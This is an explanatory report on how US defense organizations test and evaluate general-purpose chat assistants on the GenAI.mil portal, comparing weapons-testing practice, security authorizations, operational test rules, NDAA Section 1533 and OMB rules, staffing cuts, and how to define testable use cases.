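# Test and Evaluation of General-Purpose Chat Models in Defense Organizations

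## Chat assistants in defense work and the testing built for weapons

Test and evaluation means gathering evidence about how a system performs and judging whether it performs well enough for a decision, such as putting it into service. Armed forces have long done this for radars, missiles and aircraft. They now have to do it for general-purpose chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, in which a user types a request and a large language model (software that has learned statistical patterns from a vast body of text) writes a reply. Staff use these assistants to summarize, draft, look up rules and plan, and nobody lists the uses in advance.

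The main public example is GenAI.mil, a web portal that gives US Department of Defense staff access to commercial models. Since a 2025 executive order, the department has also called itself the Department of War, and many documents about the portal use that name.

### GenAI.mil

The GenAI.mil portal opened on December 9, 2025 with a single product, Google's Gemini for Government. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads its adoption of AI, announced the launch in *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). According to *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025), anyone with the department's identity card and a connection to its unclassified network could log in. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the workforce by email that he expected everyone to "log in, learn it and incorporate it into your workflows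 immediately." The site carried a reminder to double-check its output.

CDAO's announcement offered free training, but a little over a week later, staff interviewed for DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* said they had seen no comprehensive guide or formal course, only a ban on uploading personal data. An infantry corporal had already used the assistant to draft whole sets of operating procedures, while a senior enlisted leader in the Air Force had decided not to use it until someone told him which workflows it was for.

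Use still grew quickly. In February 2026 GenAI.mil passed a million users, and five of the six military branches had made it their main AI platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. By late May, 1.3 million people had used it and made more than 57 million requests, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). By early July it had almost 1.7 million users, according to Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026).

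These totals count everyone who has ever used the portal, so they don't show how many people use it regularly. In June Emil Michael, the undersecretary who heads the Pentagon's research and engineering office, said that one and a half million people were using AI "every day," DefenseScoop (2026) reported. That number is close to the cumulative count at the time, so he may have been citing total users. In September James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary in the same office, put near-daily users at about half a million, out of 1.7 million who had ever used the portal and a workforce of three million, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*. Half a million is probably the better guide to regular use. In the same week as Mazol's remarks, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a weekly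 number larger than Mazol's all-time total. Mazol's total had not changed since July, so it may have been out of date.

None of these figures, whichever is right, shows how often the answers are wrong.

On August 31, 2026, the department added two more products to the portal, OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government. Officials had also promised Anthropic's Claude, but Anthropic wanted contract terms that barred using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused, and Claude stayed off the portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT arrived after "months of security testing," according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). All three products on the portal are now cleared at Impact Level 5, the US defense cloud security level for sensitive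 unclassified data. This clearance covers data protection, not the accuracy of the products' answers.

The portal will probably expand beyond unclassified work. Mazol said in September that the department would extend commercial models to its secret and top-secret networks. The office behind the rollout also seems to have changed its name. Around October, Soldier Systems (2026) published a notice describing a "Super Intelligence Office" with CDAO's programs and a nearly identical mission statement.

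### The model and the assistant around it

OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), which announced its plans for the portal, described safeguards at both the "model and platform level." The distinction matters for testing because a language model on its own only turns text into more text, while staff on GenAI.mil use a chat assistant, in which the model is one of several parts.

One of the other parts is a set of standing instructions, which the software places before every request and which can set the tone, the format or the subjects to refuse. Another is document search, or retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds passages in the user's files or a database and adds them to the request before the model writes anything. The assistant may also have tools, such as web search or the ability to carry out a task in several steps. The last part is the interface,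 which consists of the settings, reminders, citation markers and, in Grok's case, a choice between fast and expert modes of reasoning.

Changing any of these can change the result even when the model stays the same. GenAI.mil was an early example. A defense official told DefenseScoop that the Gemini product drew by default on a stored collection of web pages, and that users could switch this off but had not been trained to look for the setting. The official called the default "catastrophic for accuracy." CDAO had presented grounding in Google Search as a reason to trust the product, saying it would make outputs reliable and sharply reduce the risk of invented answers. The two descriptions seem to concern the same feature, and neither the official nor CDAO gave a count of errors. A fairly easy test that would help settle the matter is to ask the assistant the same few hundred questions with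 the setting on and with it off, and have someone who knows the subject mark the answers.

Document search changed again in June 2026, when CDAO (2026) began moving the contents of GAMECHANGER, its search engine for more than 50,000 defense policy documents, into the Gemini product. After the change, the assistant could draw on different material to answer a question about leave or procurement rules. Test results on such questions from May would have been out of date by July, even if Google had not changed the model.

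Agent Designer also lets all three million staff build their own assistants, or "agents," without writing code and share them with colleagues, according to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*. Each agent has its own instructions and data sources, so for a tester it is another configuration on top of those the department itself installed. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that staff had made 100,000 agents by April 2026, and by late June CDAO was referring to hundreds of thousands.

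An assistant's performance also depends on what it can connect to. One official interviewed for *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) claimed that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. Some of that gap may come from the models, but the official blamed missing connections, including GenAI.mil's lack of access to email inboxes. A published score for Gemini or ChatGPT, however careful, therefore measures only one component of the assistant. It is useful for choosing between models but provides rather little information about how well a particular user's assistant will perform.

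### How testers evaluate a weapon

Militaries developed their testing methods for systems unlike chat assistants. For example, a radar contract might require the radar to detect a fighter-sized aircraft at 150 kilometers on at least 90% of passes.

Engineers do developmental testing while they are still building the radar, to find faults and check the design against the specification. They fly a target of known size along a known path, record whether the radar detects it, fix what went wrong and fly again. If the true detection rate were only 90%, the radar would detect the target on all 29 of 29 independent passes less than 5% of the time (0.9 to the power of 29 is about 0.047). Twenty-nine straight detections are therefore fairly strong evidence that the radar meets its requirement under those conditions. A test that allows one miss needs 46 passes to give the same confidence.

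Those conditions favor the radar, so operational testing follows. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) requires testers to use a system representative of the one that units will receive. Trained operators must run it in realistic conditions, including the weather and enemy threats it will meet in service. Testers take their scenarios from the concept of operations, which describes how the military intends to use the system. For the radar, this means an ordinary crew, perhaps tired, working among hills and civilian air traffic while someone tries to jam the signal.

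Operational testers then ask whether the system is effective, suitable and survivable, and, if it is a weapon, whether it is lethal. A radar is effective if it warns its crew early enough to act, which is a stricter standard than showing a detection on a screen. Suitability covers how often the radar breaks, whether ordinary maintainers can repair it, and whether it works with the unit's other systems. A survivable radar keeps working under attack, including cyberattacks.

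These distinctions help in reading official statements about chat assistants. In February 2026 the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* cited the portal's "proven reliability" and gave 100% uptime since launch as its evidence. Uptime is a proper measure of suitability because it shows whether the service was available when people logged in, but a portal with perfect uptime could still give wrong answers.

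The rules also separate a system's evaluators from the people who want it to succeed. A program office that has spent years on a radar has a strong incentive to interpret a doubtful result favorably, so the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reviews the testing of selected systems and reports on it independently of the programs that build them.

### Where the weapon model stops fitting

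Now suppose testers ask ChatGPT Mil 29 questions about travel regulations and it answers all of them correctly. The arithmetic is the same as for the radar, but the result supports a much weaker conclusion.

A test result for a chat assistant may not apply for long. Weapons change too, and Department of Defense rules require testers to review whether later hardware or software changes have invalidated data they had already accepted. But a weapon's program office normally controls what changes and when. With a commercial assistant, the vendor replaces the model as better ones appear, and the customer wants it to. According to Vincent, Michael told reporters in September that the Pentagon needed several models because the industry leader changes every month, "maybe every week." By the time a year-long testing cycle ended, the model tested would no longer be in use.

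A harder problem is deciding what the 29 questions represent. The radar requirement defines a population, aircraft of a certain size at a certain distance, and each pass in the test is a sample from it. The 29 questions sample only travel questions, so they provide little or no evidence about the 60-day training plans that one reservist asked Gemini for in the portal's first days. He told DefenseScoop that the plans were fine but generic, and lacked the military's doctrinal terms. Testers can draw scenarios from a radar's concept of operations, but Hegseth's order to the workforce named no particular task, and users have been inventing their own since. Without a defined task there is no population to sample from, and a statement like "the assistant is 95% accurate" has no clear meaning.

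A language model can also produce different text each time it receives the same request. It calculates a probability for each possible next word (or piece of a word), and the software usually picks among the likely ones partly by chance. Testers handle this the same way they handle chance in radar detection, by repeating the trial. But each radar pass ends in a detection or a miss, while two summaries of the same report can differ in every sentence and both be good, or agree in every sentence except one that drops the word "not," so someone still has to decide which differences matter.

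That decision is harder for some tasks than for others. When the assistant answers a question about regulations and cites a paragraph, a reader can check whether the paragraph supports the answer, which is fairly close to checking whether a radar detected or missed a target. A summary has no single correct wording, but a reader with the original can list the points that any good summary must contain and look for false statements. Options for an operational plan are the hardest to judge. Experienced planners may disagree about them, and because the commander will carry out at most one, nobody will learn how the others would have turned out.

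The assistant can be tested, but somebody first has to settle its configuration, its mission and its measure of success, whereas all three were already settled for the radar when it arrived.

### What carries over

Much of the older weapons-testing practice still applies to chat assistants, including independent testing, which may matter more here than with radars. The undersecretary for research and engineering oversees developmental testing under Department of Defense rules. That official's organization also owned the GenAI.mil portfolio when the portal launched, according to DefenseScoop. Michael, who holds the post, has been among the portal's most enthusiastic promoters. Independent operational testing exists to check this kind of arrangement, although nothing here shows that anyone has slanted a result.

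The practice of testing with realistic users also applies to chat assistants. A vendor's engineer knows how to phrase a request and distrusts a smooth answer. The official who complained about the stored web pages said that the average user on GenAI.mil has little or no experience with language models. If that is right, a test with expert users does not measure how the system performs in service. The equivalents of the radar test's trained operators are clerks, logisticians and staff officers with whatever training the department has given them.

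Meeting the requirement to test a representative system takes more work than it used to. For a radar, testers need hardware like what units will receive, but for an assistant they need to record which model answered, its instructions, the documents available to it, and the settings that were on. This is more pressing since the launch of ChatGPT and Grok on the portal, where users can now get "a first, second and third opinion," according to Lopez in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Testers therefore have three products to examine, and a good result for one is no evidence about the other two.

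Finally, testers can still write down a pass mark before they see any results. Department of Defense rules call for test planning to begin early enough to help shape "measurable and testable" requirements, such as the radar's 90% at 150 kilometers. CDAO's assurance that grounding in web search makes outputs reliable cannot be tested because it does not include a task or an error rate. A testable version might require that, for 200 questions about travel regulations drawn from those staff asked last month, at least 190 answers cite a paragraph that supports them, as judged by two travel specialists from outside the program. These numbers are invented, and a real office might want stricter ones.

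## Who has to test, and what each approval covers

If an office adopts the travel-regulations requirement above, no published US rule clearly obliges anyone to check ChatGPT Mil against it before staff start using the assistant. Several rules come close to requiring this. Officials must approve the assistant's security, department policy requires operational testing of much of what the Pentagon buys, and a law passed in December 2025 requires an assessment of large AI systems by 2028. Each rule covers something different, and an official can truthfully call an assistant "certified" after checking it against only one of them.

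### Security authorization at Impact Level 5

Every product on GenAI.mil holds a security authorization, which is an official's decision that a system protects data well enough to run on a network. For cloud services, the Pentagon sorts data into impact levels. Level 2 covers information that anyone may see. Levels 4 and 5 cover controlled unclassified information, such as personnel records and export-controlled drawings. Level 5 is for the more sensitive of this information and for unclassified "national security systems," which are a legal category. Level 6 covers secret information.

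To reach Level 5, a vendor documents its controls and an outside assessor examines them. The controls cover who can log in, how the service encrypts and stores data, whether other customers share the same machines, and how fast the vendor repairs known flaws. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the department's network, then grants the cloud service a provisional authorization. Finally, an official in the organization that will use the service weighs the remaining risk and signs an authorization to operate.

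Security engineers aim for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The term "integrity" can mislead, because here it means only that nobody has changed the data without permission. A false sentence that travels unaltered from the model to the user's screen has perfect integrity. For example, a sergeant might ask whether she may rent a car on an official trip, and the assistant might answer yes and cite a paragraph that the department withdrew last year. She would have to pay for the car even though every security control worked, including her identity card and the encryption on the connection, and no record leaked.

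If the vendor swapped in a model that got half of all travel questions wrong but ran it in the same protected environment, the case for the authorization would be about as strong as before. Because the authorization would be the same at almost any error rate, it is not evidence of how often the model is wrong.

CDAO nevertheless put the two subjects in adjacent sentences of its announcement when it launched the portal. The first gave the Level 5 certification and called the tools "secure for operational use." The second gave the assurance, discussed above, that web search makes Gemini's outputs reliable. A hurried reader could easily take the certification as support for the assurance. But the certification is based on a published standard and an assessor's work, while the assurance is based only on a design feature, not on any measurement. The phrase "operational use" could also mislead,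 because it sounds as though the tools had been through operational testing.

Congress has since made security reviews focus a little more on the model's behavior. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), section 1512 of that act requires a security policy for all of the department's AI. The policy must address data poisoning (corrupting the material a model learns from) and jailbreaks (requests worded to make a model ignore its rules). Encryption stops neither, so assessors will have to examine what the model does. But they will still be looking for attacks, and the case of the sergeant's assistant did not involve one.

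### Operational test rules

A duty to test a chat model's answers would most naturally appear in the Department of Defense's operational testing policy, which starts with *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the source of the radar procedures in the previous section. The instruction covers systems and services that the department buys through its formal acquisition system and some that it buys by other routes, such as missile defense. Whether it covers a commercial chat subscription depends on how the department bought the subscription, and CDAO did not name a purchasing route in its launch announcement. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, put the department's 2025 contracts with four leading AI companies at up to $200 million each.

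If the department treated the assistant as software developed for its own use, government testers would follow the developer's tests from the start, including tests of versions that nobody plans to release, and would look for gaps to fill later. This could work for the portal or for Agent Designer, but it suits Gemini poorly because the Pentagon is only one of the many customers for whom Google develops the model.

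A subscription looks more like a purchased service. For services, the instruction requires operational testing only when the purchase adds capabilities that affect how well troops can do their jobs in combat. The test strategy then concentrates on resistance to cyberattack and on whether the service works with other systems, so a tester who follows these rules could produce another security result.

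The Army, Navy and Air Force each have their own test organizations, which plan and run the trials, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GenAI.mil belongs to an office under the Secretary of Defense and serves all the services, so none of these organizations is the obvious choice to test it. Under the instruction, the head of the component responsible for a system works through a "designated" test agency, so someone would have to designate one for GenAI.mil.

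#### The manual for AI

A companion document, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), took effect on the same day in December 2024 and covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Much of it reads as if it were written with chat assistants in mind. Testers must evaluate the model together with the people and software around it. They must find out whether users can predict what the system will do, and whether users notice and react when it does something unexpected. The program manager must set criteria for retesting the system after it enters service. Test plans must also account for hallucinations, which the glossary defines as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source.

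However, the manual excludes generative AI, reinforcement learning and other "advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature, according to a paragraph on its third page. Chat models fall under this exclusion both because they are generative AI and because vendors commonly train them in part by reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for outputs that score well).

The exclusion is fairly easy to defend. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which people label examples and the model learns to reproduce the labels. It defines accuracy as the percentage of correct predictions or classifications. Testers can calculate that percentage for a program that sorts photographs into tanks and trucks, but not for a summary of a report. If the operational test office had stretched its definitions to cover chat models in late 2024, the resulting numbers would probably have meant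 little.

Some of the manual's requirements would be hard to meet for a commercial model anyway. It calls for an independent test set that shares no items with the training data and that developers never see. An office can keep its questions secret, but only the vendor could check them against the training data, and a model trained on much of the public web was almost certainly trained on the published travel regulations. A workable substitute is to write new questions about situations that appear in no document and keep them from the vendor.

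The manual also requires program managers to get testers access to training data and technical specifications, both of which commercial vendors guard. In a 2025 GAO survey of defense organizations about their AI, an Air Force respondent complained that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about data, algorithms or model characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The bill that Vincent described would require the largest AI contractors to disclose more, including security incidents, but it is only a proposal.

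The manual excludes generative AI, but the general instruction has no such exclusion. If GenAI.mil counts as an acquired system or a covered service, the department may therefore be required to conduct operational testing on it without an approved procedure for doing so.

GAO noted that in November 2025 Hegseth ordered the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements. The two 2024 documents are obvious candidates for revision, so anyone relying on either one should check for a later version.

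#### Whether the operational test office oversees GenAI.mil

The operational test office keeps a public list of programs whose testing it oversees. Under the Department of Defense instruction, a listed program can't undergo operational testing until the office has approved the plan, and the office sends its own report to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. Programs qualify if they exceed a certain cost or have "a high level of congressional or DoD interest." GenAI.mil seems to meet the second criterion easily, since the Secretary of Defense emailed the whole workforce about it. The office's director could choose to add it to the list.

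There is no public sign that he has, or that his office has reported on the portal. In a letter to Hegseth published by Senator Warren's office (2026), members of the armed services committees protested that all of his office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by July 31, 2026. They argued that the law requires an unclassified version. The lack of a public sign is therefore weaker evidence than it would have been a year ago, because if the office did write about GenAI.mil in its latest report, the public can no longer look it up there.

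### Section 1533 and its deadlines

Congress has imposed a more direct duty. Section 1533 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, orders the Secretary of Defense to assess every "major artificial intelligence system" against a common framework. The text, reproduced in U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), sets three conditions, and a system must meet all of them:

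- It is part of, or materially affects, an information system that federal security rules class as high-impact, or whose compromise would have "a serious adverse effect" on operations, assets or individuals.
- At least 500 people in the department use it each year.
- It supports military operations, training or planning, or the department's other functions, such as human resources and administration.

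GenAI.mil has about 3,400 times as many users as the threshold requires, and its users' work clearly fits the last condition. It probably meets the first condition too, since it holds sensitive unclassified data from more than a million people, and "serious adverse effect" describes only the middle of three levels in the federal standard for sorting systems by security risk.

It is less clear whether the law covers the agents that staff build on top of the portal. Suppose thirty planners at a combatant command share an agent that drafts options for operations. If the department counts GenAI.mil as one system, the law covers the agent as part of that system. If the department counts each agent separately, the planners' agent falls far below the 500-user threshold and is not covered, while an agent that formats award citations for 600 clerks may be, even though a mistake by the planners' agent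 could do far more harm. Congress seems to have seen this problem, because it also told the department to match the depth of assessment to the risk of each use. It did not explain in the law how the two rules fit together.

The framework has to contain performance standards, testing procedures, documentation requirements, security requirements and time periods for validating models. It must also provide for using assessments by other federal agencies, which could save much work when several agencies buy the same model. Perhaps the most useful provision for a chat assistant is a separate duty to develop a process for submitting, reviewing and approving individual use cases, because this brings approval close to a specific question that can be tested, such as whether the assistant may answer travel questions.

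A new cross-functional team, a group drawn from across the department, has to write the framework. The table sets its deadlines beside the rollout.

| Date | GenAI.mil | Section 1533 |
|---|---|---|
| December 9, 2025 | Portal opens with Gemini | |
| December 18, 2025 | | Becomes law |
| June 1, 2026 | About 1.3 million people have used it | Team must exist |
| August 31, 2026 | ChatGPT and Grok join | |
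| January 1, 2027 | | Department must name lead organizations for AI applications |
| June 1, 2027 | | Framework must be complete |
| January 1, 2028 | | Assessments of major systems must be complete |

Staff will have used the portal for almost 18 months before the framework is due, and for just over two years before anyone has to finish assessing it. The law does not ban using an unassessed system in the meantime. Because vendors replace their models often, an assessment finished in late 2027 will provide little evidence about the answers staff acted on in 2026.

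It is unclear whether the team exists. The deadline passed in June 2026, and the department does not seem to have announced the team. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence that it doesn't exist, because the law requires only a briefing to the defense committees within 30 days of the team's creation, and such briefings often stay private.

The team's membership is a more serious concern. The head of CDAO leads it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) reports that in August 2025 the department moved CDAO, which had answered to the deputy secretary, under the undersecretary for research and engineering. The same undersecretary oversees developmental testing and heads the organization that owned the portal at launch. The law also gives seats to the undersecretary's own office, chief information officers, AI officers from the services and commands, and the officials who run acquisition.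 It does not mention the operational test office, though the Secretary may add other members. As written, the law lets the people responsible for spreading the assistant lead the work of setting the standard for it. Adding the operational test office would take little effort and would partly fix this.

### White House rules on high-impact AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that supervises federal agencies, set its own rules in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. The memorandum defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal, material or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such AI before deployment, assess its likely impact, monitor it and ensure suitable human oversight. They had a year to put these practices in place.

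The memorandum excludes AI that forms part of a national security system, not the Defense Department as a whole. By statute, national security systems include those used for intelligence, command and control, or weapons, and others critical to directly carrying out military missions. The mission-critical part of the definition does not cover routine administrative and business applications, such as payroll, logistics and personnel management.

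An unclassified assistant that answers a pay question therefore seems to come under OMB's rules, while one that drafts options for an operational plan may not. On GenAI.mil, both requests go through the same text box. The portal's Level 5 clearance doesn't show whether OMB's rules apply, because that level accommodates both kinds of system. The department could end the uncertainty by publishing how it has categorized the portal.

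Even where the rules apply, most uses of a chat assistant would not count as high-impact. Summarizing a supplied document for a colleague, for example, is not a decision about anyone. But if a personnel officer relies on a summary of a medical file to refuse a claim, the same function has probably become high-impact, and someone has to notice the change in use even though the software is the same. Outsiders can at least consult a published inventory of AI uses at civilian agencies, but the Defense Department is exempt from submitting one, according to a GAO review of generative AI across the government.

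### The January 2026 strategy and the case for speed

In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that treats testing mainly as a source of delay. It lists test and evaluation, certification, security authorizations, and contracting as obstacles to remove, and sets up a board that can waive non-statutory requirements. It also aims to put new commercial models into use within 30 days of their public release. According to GAO's summary, the strategy also set new timelines for AI development and required the department to measure how new AI affects the mission. Those measurements could be useful, since operational testers assess much the same thing. But an office could report hours saved as mission impact without counting wrong answers.

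Much of the operational test policy described above is the department's own, so the department can waive it. The board cannot waive Section 1533, because it is a statute. Although its deadlines are distant, Section 1533 is probably the firmest existing obligation to test GenAI.mil's answers.

The department has a real case for speed. GAO, which audits it, found in 2025 that the Pentagon expected its major weapon programs to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from about 10 in 2019. That schedule would be far too slow for a chat assistant. Hegseth told an audience at the National War College in November 2025 that the department meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," as quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By this reasoning, a soldier with a slightly faulty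 new weapon may be safer than one still waiting for it. Andrew Mapes, a CDAO official, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that moving his office under the undersecretary sent "strong signals" that the technology was now a priority.

There are two objections to applying this argument to the assistant. The first is that testing often gets blamed for delays it only reveals. GAO called testing the "canary in the coal mine" because programs start with unrealistic plans, testers find the faults, and those faults, which would still be there without the tests, delay the schedule.

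The second is that Hegseth's trade works only if there is time between buying a system and depending on it. With a missile, the department can accept a riskier purchase and still find problems in training, before anyone fires it at an enemy. Staff began using GenAI.mil for real work the day it opened, so any risk the department accepted in buying it became an operational risk the same day.

Many uses of a chat model shouldn't have to wait for an operational test. If the first draft of a newsletter is clumsy, its author loses five minutes. The argument for speed is strong for such uses, but it weakens as errors become more serious or harder to spot. An approval for the whole portal covers every use, regardless of how serious or hard to spot its errors are.

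The department's earlier AI policy also held that testing could help adoption. According to GAO, the department argued in its 2022 plan for "Responsible AI," its term for safe and trustworthy AI, that trust speeds adoption by overcoming hesitation. One small piece of evidence for this is the Air Force leader who would not use GenAI.mil until someone told him which workflows it was for. A published test result for even one common task might have persuaded him sooner than an email from the Secretary.

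### Who is left to do the work

Suppose the department decided tomorrow to test the assistant thoroughly. It would have fewer people to do it than it had two years ago.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the operational test office. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cited an internal review that found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of good systems to troops. The office went from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30, and its oversight list shrank from 265 programs to 173, according to the lawmakers' letter from Senator Warren's office, which took the figures from GAO. Staffing had partly recovered, to 45 posts, by September 2025, Military Times reported. By these figures, the office went from about two programs per civilian post to nearly four, though this ratio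 is crude because some posts are administrative and the count excludes military staff.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. The officials who follow individual programs told the auditors that they now had more programs, programs in unfamiliar fields, or both. They thought this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. GAO identified this as a risk but did not report a case in which a faulty system had reached troops. The cuts do not explain every program that left the list, because some had finished testing and the department had canceled or merged others.

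For AI, where the cuts fell may matter more than their size. Military Times reported that the office closed two directorates, one of which handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. The promised update on generative AI sounds like work for that directorate. New units for cyber and space grew faster than most of the office. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress also protected security testing by barring the department from eliminating certain cyber red teams without first giving Congress a certification. But security testing was already the best-covered part of the assistant's approval.

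CDAO is also short of staff. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the department authorized ten posts for its Responsible AI work in 2023 and had filled three by February 2026. GAO lists test and evaluation, assessment, and monitoring among the Responsible AI division's tasks. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the current restructuring. Bot Mutiny reported that 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan remained unfinished as of April 2026.

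The council that is supposed to coordinate this work across the department did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials blamed competing priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, officials in four organizations ran into problems they thought the council could have helped with. The council has since met again, but it has no charter that sets its duties or how often it meets, and GAO warned that it could stop meeting again. The department agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to write a charter and to address the staffing shortage.

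GAO's survey gives a rare view of what happens further down. The auditors asked ten defense organizations, including the five services under the department's military branches and Cyber Command, about one AI use case each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, the answers included these:

- Six respondents said their offices had identified operational risks, and four said they had not.
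- Seven expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know.
- Four said that none of the requirements for their system matched the department's Responsible AI principles.

The three "don't know" answers are perhaps the most revealing, because each organization was reporting on a single system it had been asked about. But ten cases cannot represent the whole department, as GAO cautioned. The survey shows how organizations handled AI projects they knew they had, and GAO's examples included automatic target recognition. It ran from June to August 2025, months before GenAI.mil opened.

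Offices may not know all the ways people use a chat assistant, and they cannot assign testers to uses that nobody has listed. CDAO officials counted 378 AI use cases across the department in February 2026 and thought the true number was higher. GenAI.mil passed a million users the same month, and 378 entries cannot separately list everything those users were asking Gemini to do.

### Britain's JSP 936

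Britain's Ministry of Defence assigns the same duties through one directive, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, published in November 2024. The directive covers AI across defense, so officials don't have to decide first whether a chat assistant counts as an acquisition program. Each major part of the ministry names a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for how that organization follows the directive and whom staff can ask who should have checked an assistant. Teams must assess a system's ethical risks and test and verify it throughout its life. More serious risks need approval from more senior people, up to ministers in the most serious cases. Teams still have to set their own pass marks for each system.

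## Defining the use to be tested

A team has to choose something narrower than "the assistant" to test before it can set a pass mark. GAO defines a use case as a specific scenario in which people employ AI. That definition covers both "drafting documents" and "drafting the annual fuel report from these six spreadsheets," but only the second is specific enough to clearly fail a test. Testers need a tighter definition, in which a use case is one defined task together with its users, inputs, output, checks and consequences of error.

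Officials have tended to describe GenAI.mil's limits as things staff may not do. In June 2026, Emil Michael compared the rules to those barring staff from certain searches in a web browser, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). The comparison works for forbidden content, but unlike a browser, the assistant writes new text, so a user can follow every rule and still send Congress a false number.

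### What staff already do with it

Michael's main example was the reports that Congress requires. He described loading all the papers for an annual report into the assistant and getting a draft in five hours, instead of the 200 hours of staff time it would otherwise take. Congress required about 1,400 reports from the department in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, according to *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026).

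Michael offered the two numbers in passing and cited no measurement. It also matters what the five hours include. If a report contained 150 factual statements and a careful person needed four minutes to check each one against its source, the checking alone would take ten hours. Either the report had fewer statements, or someone checked it after the five hours, or nobody checked all of it.

A second official, Jacob Glassman, said that he had asked a short-staffed team to write a congressional report with GenAI.mil. About a week later the team told him it was "the best report we've written in the past five years." The team was judging its own work, and Glassman did not say which report it was. A fairer comparison would be easy to make. An experienced reader in another office could rank that report and the four before it, with the dates removed, and mark the false statements in each.

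Other known uses are more modest. Michael mentioned job descriptions, and DefenseScoop imagined a contracting officer at Fort Hood using generative AI for contract support. An article in Small Wars Journal described leaders across the armed forces using language models to write evaluations, awards, memos and counseling statements (written records of performance talks with subordinates). The article relied on a quick web search, which shows that the practice exists but not how common it is. The practice probably predates the portal, since *Army Advocates Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence by Soldiers* (2024) reported that troops might already be using AI for evaluations and award recommendations. At the time, the Army's chief information officer was encouraging the use of such tools, while the Navy and Space Force urged caution or barred them.

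A tester should treat award citations and performance evaluations as separate use cases, because the subject of a document is a poor guide to its risk. Both draw on the same notes about the same sergeant and may read much alike. If the assistant inflates the citation, the usual result is embarrassment, but if it leaves a deployment out of the evaluation, the sergeant may lose a promotion, and the board has no way of noticing the omission.

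The department probably knows more about how its staff use AI than it has published. Michael said that officials do case studies of what people use the portal for and then spread those uses. GAO describes policy "sandboxes," in which officials compare AI use cases with existing policy to find gaps, risks and performance problems. The case studies and sandboxes would give a tester a good first list of uses, although the case studies will tend to leave out failures because officials collect them to spread the uses they describe.

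### What the Pentagon's guidance asks testers to write down

The Pentagon has published several guides that help define the use to be tested. Most were written for single-purpose systems, but together they suggest a workable order of steps.

A sensible first step is to ask whether the task needs a language model. CDAO's GenAI Toolkit, released in December 2024, includes a prescreening guide for this question (CDAO, *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo*, 2024). To answer it, a project leader has to state the operational need before choosing the tool. For totaling a column of fuel receipts, for example, a spreadsheet should be enough. The rest of the toolkit provides questions for each stage of a project. In all, the toolkit adds 33 tools for the risks of generative AI to a toolkit from 2023.

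The toolkit is the only one of the guides that CDAO wrote specifically for generative AI, but it still assumes a project with a leader. A corporal who opens GenAI.mil to draft operating procedures has no project or project leader. The toolkit is better suited to an agent made in Agent Designer, because someone builds the agent for a purpose and could answer the toolkit's questions while building it.

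The concept of employment describes who will use the system, for what, and how. It is a main focus of the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams. The guidebook encourages testers to help shape the concept while the system is still changing. It also calls on them to make sure that a requirement is testable in practice as well as in principle, meaning that someone could build a workable test program for it.

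For chat assistants, it is useful to distinguish requirements that are testable in principle from those that are testable in practice. "No summary may omit a point the commander would have wanted" is testable in principle, but the commander would have to read every original. The requirement becomes testable in practice if "a point the commander would have wanted" is replaced with "an item from a list that two staff officers drew up beforehand."

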